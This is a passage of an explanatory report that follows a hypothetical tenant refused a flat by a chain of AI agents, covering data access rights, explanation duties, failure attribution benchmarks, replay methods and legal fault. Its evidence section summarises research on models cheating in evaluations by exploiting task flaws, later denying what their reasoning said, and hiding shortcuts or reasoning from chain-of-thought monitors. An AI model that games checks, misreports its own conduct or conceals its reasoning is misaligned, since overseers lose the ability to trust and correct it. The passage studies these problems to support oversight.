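In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a customer could find out when and why staff had looked up his data, but not normally which members of staff had done it. That exception protects employees' privacy, which software doesn't have, so the agency would struggle to justify hiding which AI agent opened the file. It could still remove the lettings manager's name.

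Spain's regulator, the AEPD, says that using agents shouldn't reduce people's rights. It wants organisations to design an agent's memory and logs so that the organisations can answer requests for access, correction and erasure. It adds that prompts typed by people could fall within a "duly justified" access request, but doesn't specify whether the request would come from the person who typed the prompt or from someone mentioned in it. If the lettings manager had typed "be careful with this applicant", the tenant would have a good argument for seeing it. A standing instruction about all applicants would be harder to get through an access request.

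### The explanation required by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The leading case on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court enforcing that finding then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

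The CJEU answered that the customer could demand an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen). The customer must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court said a company can't comply just by handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

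So the letting agency couldn't comply by emailing the tenant all 40 log entries. A general description of how its agents work wouldn't do either, because the account has to cover what happened to this application. Something like this would be a good start:

*Our agent received a debt record from a data supplier and marked you as a payment risk. It asked you for documents by post at 12 Mill Lane. No documents came, so our rule closed your file.*

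Explaining how different data would have changed the result is harder. A scoring company can change one number and recalculate, but an agent may take a different path each time it runs, as the AEPD warns. The agency would therefore have to repeat the application many times, with and without the debt record, to answer honestly.

In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Douglas argues that after-the-fact explanations of complex models are only approximations and may create misplaced trust. He therefore doubts that the law can get the explanations it requires, and would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to interpret. The objection is strong for a credit model, where the calculation is most of the procedure. But much of an agent's procedure happens outside the model, in the data it fetched, the rules it applied and the messages it sent.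 An operator can report all of that accurately even if nobody can explain why the model chose the words "payment risk".

Companies can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the tenant can see. This is fairer than letting the company decide, although it could take a long time. As with SCHUFA, UK courts don't have to follow the judgment.

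### When several companies ran the chain

The judgment helps the tenant because the company that had to explain itself wasn't the company that refused the contract. But the case concerned one score from one company, and this right to an explanation applies only where there is an Article 22 decision.

Which company must explain a step depends on each company's legal role. On the AEPD's analysis, a service that handles personal data for the operator's purposes is a processor, acting on the operator's behalf. A company that supplies personal data from its own records is generally a controller and must answer for its own handling of the data. The letting agency would then have to explain the scheduling vendor's choice of viewing slot as well as its own agent's steps, and the data supplier would have to explain separately how it matched the debt.

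Nobody has a clear duty to explain how the pieces fit together. The most sensible reading of "actually applied" is that the agency must at least explain what it did with the supplier's record, because it relied on that record. The AEPD also expects operators to document their data flows and identify each outside company and its role. An agency that had done this could quickly tell the tenant whom else to ask.

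### What can get in the way

The tenant needs to see some of the debt record to show that the debt isn't theirs, but the record is about a stranger. If the agency withholds all of it to protect the stranger's privacy, the tenant can't correct the mistake. A partial copy would usually solve this. The agency could remove the stranger's address and account number but leave the creditor's name, the date of the debt and the details the supplier used to match the debt to the tenant. The tenant could then recognise that they had never borrowed from that company.

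An access request also can't recover data that no longer exists. In the UK, destroying data to avoid disclosing it after a request is an offence, but there is a defence if the data would have been deleted anyway. Automatic deletion of a log after 30 days could easily qualify. The tenant should therefore also use Article 18, which lets people require an organisation to keep their data if they need it for a legal claim.

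Records held abroad are easier to obtain if the company holding them works for the agency, because the agency must answer the request wherever its processor's servers are. The GDPR may also apply to a foreign company that acts for itself, but someone who has lost £1,500 has little prospect of enforcing it overseas and would do better to ask the agency for its copy of whatever that company sent.

The record may also be too long to read easily. In *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Mills reports a researcher's view that agents produce too much activity for humans to monitor without more AI. The researcher was discussing the attack on Hugging Face, which was far larger than a letting application, but even 40 steps may include hundreds of pages of retrieved text. The tenant should ask for both a short explanation and the full entries in a searchable file. An adviser or an AI tool could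 then search for the old address or the word "debt". If an AI tool summarises the file, somebody should check the summary's important claims against the original entries.

### Would a court case get more?

In a larger civil claim in England, disclosure goes further than an access request. Each side normally has to disclose the documents it relies on and those that damage its own case or support the other side's. These could include the agent's instructions and the rule that closed the file. Parties must also preserve relevant documents once they expect a court case. Discovery in the US is often broader.

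The tenant probably wouldn't benefit from any of this. A £1,500 claim would normally go to the small claims track, where the usual disclosure rules don't apply and each side generally sends only the documents it wants to use. The letting agency could produce the entry for step 40 and leave out step 14. A judge can order more disclosure, but the tenant would have to know what to ask for. The EU's new rules on defective products include a disclosure duty, but it helps only with product claims.

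For small losses, then, the access request is likely to be the better tool, and the tenant should make it before starting a claim.

### What the tenant should request

| Order | Whom to ask | What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediately | The letting agency | Keep all records for reference 4471, and tell suppliers to do the same | Some logs may be about to expire |
| 2. In the same letter | The letting agency | All data about the tenant, including log entries, memory notes and letters with the addresses used; the source of each item; the names of other companies involved; an explanation of any automated decision | This should reveal the debt record and the "payment risk" note |
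| 3. Once the agency names it | The data supplier | The debt record, its source, how the supplier matched it and who else received it; a correction | The supplier could send the same mistake to the next landlord |
| 4. If the agency can't explain the viewing slot | The scheduling vendor | What it received about the tenant and how it chose the slot | It may have the only record |
| 5. If the cause is still unclear | The letting agency | The agent's instructions, the closing rule and the model version used at the time | The agency may refuse, because these aren't personal data, but a reviewer will want them |

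The tenant can make the second request without knowing that step 14 exists. They should also collect their own evidence, such as a dated email giving the agency their new address. That email could be better evidence about step 31 than anything in the agent's log.

The company that made the language model can wait, since it probably couldn't find the tenant among its customers' records.

### Which records to trust most

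Anyone reviewing the case should give the most weight to records that the agent couldn't have written. For what the agent did, a reasonable order is:

1. **Records made by outside systems.** The mailing service's own list shows whether it sent a letter to 12 Mill Lane, and the bank's records show whether the deposit arrived.
2. **The agent's tool calls.** If the surrounding software records each call and its result automatically, the reviewer can see what the agent read and what it changed. The operator still controls this log, so it helps if an outsider holds a fingerprint of it.
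3. **The agent's written reasoning.** This is the text that a model produces while working out what to do, often called its chain of thought. It may explain a choice that the tool calls only show.
4. **The agent's later summary of itself.** A model that answers "why did you do that?" is producing new text, and may not have access to what it wrote at the time.

The records are ordered by how well they show what the agent did, not by whether their contents are true. The debt record is good evidence of what the agency's agent received, but very poor evidence that the tenant owed anything.

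A tool call can also look more successful than it was. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. A model may seem to have completed a task when it has exploited a flaw in the task. A reviewer who sees the log entry "documents requested: complete" should therefore read the letter itself.

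Self-reports are rightly ranked last. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads a lot of models' reasoning for his work. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about an interview with him, reports that a model that has repeatedly used an odd word in its reasoning may later deny having used it. The agent's statement that the "payment risk" note made no difference is similarly unreliable. If the statement accurately summarises the log, the reviewer could get the same information by reading the log.

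The reviewer should also check whether the "reasoning" on file is the agent's original text or a summary. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes what reasoning developers gave their customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries rather than the original text. Anthropic's options included the full text and a summary written by a model, but some of its newest models left the reasoning out by default. A letting agency may therefore believe it has stored its agent's reasoning when it has stored another model's summary of it.

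### Does written reasoning show what drove an action?

An agent's record is often reliable, but researchers are becoming less confident that it is. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might get worse. By December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

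One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the AISI study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it managed problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding that a letting applicant with an unpaid debt is a payment risk is surely easier than solving either kind of problem, although it isn't a maths task. The agent could have reached that conclusion without writing anything about the debt.

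AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. Nobody told the letting agency's agent to leave anything out, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about the agent's recorded reasoning, but not to suspect that it omitted something.

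In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training and some changes to a model's design improved its ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could each give it more control over what it wrote. Wang and colleagues accept that their measures are imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to rely on as models improve.

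Earlier in 2026, OpenAI was more optimistic because it had found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and got worse at it with more training after the initial stage. That finding is hard to reconcile with the later result on reinforcement learning, so a reviewer shouldn't assume it still holds for a newer model.

A small training run at Google, not part of any production model, suggests that a developer can make a model's reasoning less informative without meaning to. The training put pressure on the reasoning as well as the results. Signs that the model was taking shortcuts to get a better score rose by 26%, while its use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. These figures are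 from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

A reviewer at a letting agency can't tell whether anything similar happened to the model they're dealing with. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that making AI more capable mustn't make it harder for people to scrutinise. Developers could make a modest start by telling operators whether they supply the model's full reasoning or a summary, and whether training ever penalised the content of that reasoning.

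Despite these problems, the reasoning has some value. At the end of Google's training run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In AISI's tests, monitors that saw only actions also missed more of what recent models did, so operators should keep the reasoning.

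### What a reviewer can infer

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between asking what steps a model took and asking why it did something. The tool calls should show whether the agent took the step of opening the debt record. But the written reasoning may be the only direct evidence of why it wrote the "payment risk" note, including whether the debt was the cause. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main evidence.

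The reviewer should treat what the reasoning contains differently from what it leaves out. A plain statement that the agent relied on the debt is fairly good evidence against the agency, especially if the log shows that the agent had just read the record. Silence about the debt is weak evidence in the agency's favour. Here is how that might work for the tenant, with invented examples of reasoning:

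| What the reasoning contains | What the reviewer can infer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Unpaid debt on file, so mark as payment risk" | The debt probably led to the note | Whether the agent read record D-881 before step 14 |
| "Two addresses found, use the first" | The agent probably saw the new address | What the database returned before step 31 |
| "Slots assigned in order of application" | Very little | The times of the other applications and the slots they received |
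| No mention of the debt | Almost nothing | Whether the debt record was in the text given to the model |
| An unclear phrase or private shorthand | Nothing, until other records make its meaning clear | The tool calls immediately before and after it |

Shorthand may be more common than the tenant would expect. Schoen estimates that certain words that recur in models' reasoning have close to their normal English meaning only about a third of the time. If "risk" appears in a sentence that makes no sense, a reviewer shouldn't treat the word as evidence for either side.

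Sometimes there will be no record to check the agent's stated reasoning against. If the scheduling vendor didn't record what its sub-agent read at step 23, nobody can establish whether the "payment risk" note kept the tenant from getting an earlier viewing. The letting agency chose the vendor and could have required better records, so this question shouldn't be decided in its favour merely because the reasoning on file looks innocent.

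## Locating the step that caused the harm

A reviewer who has all 40 log entries and believes them still has to work out which step caused the tenant to lose the flat. Researchers use the term failure attribution for working out from a trajectory which agent and step caused a failure. Most of them want to debug software, so they test their methods on agents that write code, search the web or serve simulated customers.

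The methods have improved quickly since 2025. But on naturally occurring failures, the best methods here still miss the exact step almost half the time, and about three-quarters of the time when the log is long. People also often disagree about which step is the right one. The methods are therefore useful for deciding which records to read first, but a poor basis for deciding who should pay for the harm.

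### What makes a step decisive

The usual definition relies on an imagined correction. Write Z(τ) = 1 if the trajectory τ failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i) be the trajectory that would have resulted if someone had corrected the action at step i and let the agents carry on from there. Step i is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i)) = 0.

The decisive error step is the earliest step that meets this condition, and the responsible agent is the one that took it. Several steps can meet the condition, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the people who label the test cases choose the earliest by convention. The failure may not become visible until much later, as happened for the tenant at step 40.

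The definition assumes that everyone knows what failure means. For the letting agency, its agent may have done well, because somebody rented the flat and the software closed an incomplete file without errors. So before using any of these methods, the reviewer has to choose which outcome to explain. Here, that outcome is the tenant losing the flat. If it were the agency mishandling personal data, the step that caused it might be different.

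The definition also treats success as all or nothing. Agents behave partly at random, so a correction usually changes only the chance of success. It's unclear whether a correction that would have saved the tenancy six times out of ten meets the definition.

### Five ways to search a trajectory

The simplest method is to give a language model, called a judge, the whole log and ask it which agent and step caused the failure. This takes only one request, but *FALAT* (2026) warns that a judge reading the log as one flat text is vulnerable to position bias, where a step's place in the log affects the answer. The judge also has little chance to revise its first idea. In tests reported in *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a judge using GLM-5.2 named the exact step in only 17.9% of failures but came within three steps in 68.5%.

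A judge can also check the log step by step, stopping when it finds an error. This makes it look closely at each action, but it may stop at a harmless slip or miss an error that looks fine at the time. For example, when the data supplier's agent attached the debt record at step 6, nothing in the log showed that the debt was someone else's.

In a binary search, the judge picks the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. Six questions can narrow 40 steps to one. If the judge answers the first question wrong, the rest of the search excludes the right step. The tenancy log has a mistake in each half, at steps 6 and 31, so the first question has no good answer.

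Other methods build a graph of which steps relied on which earlier ones. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, links each tool request to its result and each piece of information to the later steps that relied on it. It then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces their sources and effects, and has a model choose among those steps. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in the table at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA chose step 16 because the table was correct.

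Suppose the letting agency's agent emails reminders about missing documents to everyone except applicants marked as payment risks. A graph of the tenancy case would then have two branches. One runs from the debt record to the "payment risk" note and then to the reminder that was never sent. The other runs from the old address to the request that the tenant never saw. They meet at step 40, when the file closes. The reviewer would probably learn more from this graph than from the single step that DeFA would have to choose at the end.

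All four of these methods rely on a model's untested prediction of what a correction would have done. Replay tests the correction by using software to restore the situation before a step, correct the action and let the agent continue. It is the most convincing method and the hardest to carry out.

### Results on natural failures

The usual starting point is the 2025 Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures by teams of agents, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive error step. The best method at the time identified the right agent in about 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. DeFA now identifies the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. Some of the improvement comes from better models, since binary search, one of the original methods, finds the right step in 37.5% of cases with a 2026 model.

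Some of the labels are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted cases ended in a crash after a model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those, the experiment's script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written, yet the labels attribute the failure to an agent, most often the one browsing the web. A method that always picks an agent would also be unable to identify the fixed rule that closed the tenant's file as the cause.

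Finding the step is harder in long logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors came at least 48 steps before the end. The paper's method retrieves likely steps and checks whether each error was already in the instructions that the agent received. It identified the responsible role in 51.1% of cases and the exact step in 24.1%. Always choosing the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would identify the right role in 40.3% of cases. FALAT, which had done well on Who&When, found only 2.8% of the steps with the same inexpensive model, but did better with stronger ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

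Incomplete records also make it harder to find the step that went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failures in full, including the instructions and messages each agent received. A judge that could search these full records named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. The tenant is likely to have the less complete kind of record. It would be unfair for the letting agency to withhold the agent's instructions and then ask the tenant to prove which step went wrong.

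| Test set | How the failures arose | Average steps | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | Naturally | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA in 2026 | Naturally | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | Naturally | Not reported | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Naturally | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA on 300 text cases | Researchers planted an error | 7.5 in the full set | 85.4% | 80.3% |

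The sets differ in how steps are counted and blame is assigned, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The agent score in the last row covers 89 of the 300 cases.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers caused deliberately. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, planted an error there and let the run continue. They kept only the runs in which the planted error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gives them good evidence for each label, an advantage over asking someone to read a log and decide.

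But planting the error also makes the step easier to find. The runs are short, and everything before the planted error came from a successful run, so there are fewer competing explanations. Even a judge that read the whole log at once found 69.7% of the steps in Deng and colleagues' test, using the same model that found 17.9% on Who&When. The tenancy case looks much more like those in Who&When.

Planting an error can also leave marks that have nothing to do with why the run failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two systems in *Who&When Pro* whose text logs include the agent's reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on the reasoning for one step at a time, so it couldn't compare that step with the rest of the run. It still found the planted error in 100% of runs from one system and 95% from the other.

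In the first system, called ALFAgent, the reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so anyone could find the error by choosing the last step with any reasoning, without reading it. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, compared with at most nine points for judges that hadn't trained on the labels.

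This doesn't show that DeFA's 80.3% is spurious, since DeFA prompts general-purpose models and doesn't train on the labels. Training can also help. *AgenTracer* describes a small trained model that beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18 points. But a company selling a trained judge to letting agencies should have to show that the judge works on natural failures. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao's simple classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, although the two groups also involved different kinds of task.

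Natural failures can have predictable labels too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right for 67% to 96% of failures in some sets of customer service tasks. Most of these agents had stopped before finishing the job, without taking any action that made success impossible, so by convention the label went to the point where they stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

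The same rule applied to the tenancy would choose step 40, which tells the tenant very little about what went wrong.

### Do people agree?

Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students label the failures in their study. When two students worked on the same case, they named the same step only 40.3% of the time and the same role 66.1% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the two answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and dropped cases that remained unclear.

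Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely. Before discussing the difficult cases, they scored 0.72 for identifying the agent and 0.64 for identifying the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement is probably due to carelessness, since reading 156 steps is tedious. But *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several reasonable explanations and that benchmarks should not require just one. It attributes much of the models' apparent weakness to restrictive labels. The argument has some merit, since one reviewer could blame the debt record and another the address without either misreading the tenant's file.

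*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also found runs that failed without any single decisive mistake, and runs that succeeded even though it had labeled a decisive mistake in them. Looking only for the first error misses those failures and can exaggerate the importance of mistakes that didn't stop a run from succeeding.

### Rerunning the agent with one step corrected

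Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, show how to test a diagnosis by replay:

1. Restore the exact situation before the chosen step.
2. Replace the agent's action with a corrected one.
3. Let the same agent finish the task, and repeat this five times.
4. Do the same with the original action left in place.
5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

Steps 4 and 5 matter because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. If it succeeds in four of five corrected runs and one of five uncorrected runs, the correction's effect is 60 percentage points, not 80. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

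They caution that a repair can succeed at a step other than the one where the original mistake was made. The letting agency's agent might have saved the tenancy by telephoning the tenant at step 35, but that doesn't mean anything went wrong at that step.

Replay can also show how a failure develops. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from many points in their own failed runs and measured how often they went on to succeed. Write V(t) for the chance of success after step t. The share of the failure that belongs to step t is then

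(V(t − 1) − V(t)) / V(0).

When a run fails, a step that reduced the agent's chance of success from an initial 80% to 60% accounts for a quarter of the loss. The shares for all the steps in a failed run add up to one.

Of the 47 failures measured for the main agent, 30 were gradual, with no single step accounting for at least half of the loss. The most damaging step was usually unremarkable, such as reading a file and drawing the wrong conclusion. The judges mostly named other steps, and in 66% of the cases where a judge named a step, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen there at all. The two newest judges also found a "mistake" in eight out of ten successful runs.

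These curves took an average of 331 reruns per failure. Even then, when Shen and colleagues simulated repeating the whole procedure, it identified the same step as the most damaging only 28% of the time. They were more confident about the point of no return, after which the agent almost never succeeds.

A replay is good evidence only if it faithfully restores the original situation. Shen and colleagues managed this for 74% of the runs they tried, working with sealed computers that had no network connection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a restoration can look right when it isn't. They saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate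 and in 20 at the higher rate.

The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every copy matched the original. The differences hadn't changed the final result in any of their tests, which involved no language model, but nobody could have known that in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who claims to have found a cause to report how closely an uncorrected rerun matches the original, and a letting agency that relies on replay should have to do the same.

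Rerunning the tenancy would be harder still. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) leaves out tools with real side effects, and a rerun shouldn't send more letters or offer the flat to someone else. The letting agency would therefore have to simulate the landlord, the other applicants, both outside companies and the tenant. Whether the simulated tenant sent the documents in time would depend on the assumptions made about the tenant.

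Some methods predict part of the result instead of executing it. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest correction that would make a failed run succeed, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its software predicts what would have followed the correction when it can't execute those steps. An operator should tell the reviewer whether it executed the steps or predicted them.

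### Sharing the cause between steps 6 and 31

Suppose the letting agency overcomes these problems and estimates the tenant's chance of getting the flat:

| What it corrects | Chance of getting the flat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Step 6, the stranger's debt | 0.6 |
| Step 31, the old address | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

If only step 6 is corrected, there is no "payment risk" note, so the agent emails a reminder and the tenant often responds in time. If only step 31 is corrected, the documents arrive, but the debt still counts against the tenant.

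Testing each step separately assigns 0.6 to step 6 and 0.5 to step 31. The total, 1.1, counts some of the loss twice. Shah avoids this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages what each correction adds across every possible order of making the corrections.

| Order | Added by correcting step 6 | Added by correcting step 31 |
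|---|---|---|
| Step 6, then step 31 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Step 31, then step 6 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Average | **0.55** | **0.45** |

The shares add up to 1, the full difference between correcting neither step and correcting both. In an artificial example where two steps caused a failure only in combination, Shah's software gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an unrelated third step almost nothing, which is close to the right answer.

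The usual rule of blaming the earliest decisive error gives a very different result. If a 0.6 chance counts as success, step 6 gets all of the blame and step 31 gets none. The letting agency could then blame its data supplier and say nothing about having written to the wrong address. If only certain success counts, neither step is a decisive error, so the rule blames neither for the tenant's loss of the flat.

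The Shapley shares are fairer, but they look more precise than they are. With two steps, the gap between the steps' shares equals the gap between their separate effects, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If each estimate came from 20 reruns, the margin of error on that gap would be about ±0.3, so step 31 could easily have the larger share. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 200 reruns of each version, even if the simulation were perfect.

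The shares also depend on which steps the reviewer includes. Suppose the letting agency's agent should have checked the debt before writing "payment risk" at step 14. Correcting either step 6 or step 14 would then have removed the note, and correcting both would have had no further effect. Averaged over the six possible orders of the three steps, the shares are about 0.28 for step 6, 0.28 for step 14 and 0.43 for step 31. The data supplier's share falls from 0.55 to 0.28, and the agency's rises from 0.45 to about 0.72, only because the reviewer decided that the agency ought to have checked, with no new evidence about what happened.

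### Technical cause and legal fault

A step is a technical cause if correcting it would have changed the outcome. Legal fault also depends on what duty each company owed the tenant and whether it met that duty. Replaying the steps cannot establish either.

A step can cause harm without anyone being at fault. If the scheduling vendor assigned viewings in the order people applied, somebody had to be last, even if an earlier slot would have saved the tenancy. A company can also be at fault for something that didn't cause the loss. The letter to the old address may have revealed the tenant's affairs to a stranger, which would be wrong even if another applicant had been certain to get the flat.

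Ideas about duty also get into the technical labels. When one agent makes a mistake and another has the job of catching it, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the agent that missed it. This is reasonable, but a judge that scores well on their labels has partly learned their view of who should have done what. Different rules, each with something to be said for it, lead to four different steps in the tenancy:

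| Rule | Step it selects | Whose agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| The last step | 40, closing the file | The letting agency's |
| The earliest decisive error | 6, attaching the debt | The data supplier's |
| The check that should have caught the error | 14, writing the note, if the agent had to check debts | The letting agency's |
| The last point where a different choice could have saved the run | 31, using the old address, if the agent might have chosen the new one | The letting agency's |

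When an operator reports that its software has found the cause, the reviewer should ask which rule the software used. The data supplier and the letting agency would each obviously prefer a rule that places the cause with someone else.

### Using the results in a dispute

English civil courts generally decide facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether something is more likely than not. DeFA's 52.7% doesn't meet that test by itself, because it is an average over 184 failures of other systems, not the probability that DeFA is right about this tenant. That probability could be much lower if the log is long or missing instructions.

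Agreement between judges doesn't help much unless the judges are substantially different. In Shen and colleagues' tests, two closely related GPT-6 models gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, while three judges from different model families all agreed on only three runs. A letting agency that reported that two versions of the same model agreed would have added very little evidence.

These tools are still worth using to decide where to look. DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of the Who&When failures, which could save a reviewer a lot of reading. The reviewer could ask for several candidate steps and check each against outside evidence, such as the creditor's name for step 6 and the tenant's dated email for step 31.

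The reviewer may not have to choose between those two mistakes, because correcting either would have given the tenant at least an even chance of the flat. That is a good reason to reconsider the application. The exact shares matter more if the companies later argue about the cost, but hundreds of reruns would be hard to justify with £1,500 at stake.

An operator also shouldn't reject a complaint because its software found no error. Two of the older judges in Shen and colleagues' study returned "no mistake" for 11 and 13 of the 47 failed runs, respectively. At that rate, a letting agency that relied on either judge would turn away about a quarter of the people whose applications had gone wrong.

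## Deciding which person or company is responsible

A wrong debt record and an old address led to the loss of the flat, but knowing this does not settle who should pay for it. Agents from three companies took part, none of the companies' staff meant any harm, and most of the 40 steps were reasonable.

Several kinds of legal claim can make a company pay even if nobody made a decision. A data protection claim against the letting agency is probably the tenant's best option. Courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, don't cover such losses.

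### Many hands and the nearest human

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's policies that it can be difficult, even in principle, to decide who is morally responsible for the results. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s after mistakes by several groups.

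Sometimes nobody is blamed because nobody knows what happened, and better records would solve that. The problem is harder when everyone knows what happened but nobody did enough wrong to deserve much blame. Suppose the data supplier's software matches debts correctly 999 times in 1,000, the lettings manager wrote a sensible rule about missing documents, and the scheduling vendor gave out viewings in the order people applied. Each could show that it had behaved about as well as other companies do, but the tenant would still have lost £1,500.

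In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite result, in which one person gets nearly all of the blame. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human closest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had suddenly disconnected in bad weather and years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height.

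The nearest human may deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and put one person in the car instead of two.

At the letting agency, the nearest human would be whoever clicked to confirm closing the file. If nobody did, the nearest human might well be the tenant, since the file shows that they never sent their documents.

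### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the tenant would have to prove that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

Few of the agent's steps look careless by themselves, so the tenant would do better to criticise how the letting agency set the agent up. A reasonable agency might have confirmed each applicant's address before posting anything, or asked an employee to telephone people whose files were about to close. The tenant doesn't always need to explain what went on inside the software. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, points out that a court may infer fault from the mere fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. Posting a letter to an address that the tenant had already replaced is a somewhat similar error, but giving somebody the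 last viewing slot isn't.

The company might reply that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that this unpredictability strains negligence law, because developers can't predict a particular mistake and users can't predict which tools an agent will use. But English courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a company can foresee that an applicant could lose a flat if a letter goes to the wrong address. Yao accepts that this broad test can establish a duty, but says it doesn't help courts divide the fault among several companies.

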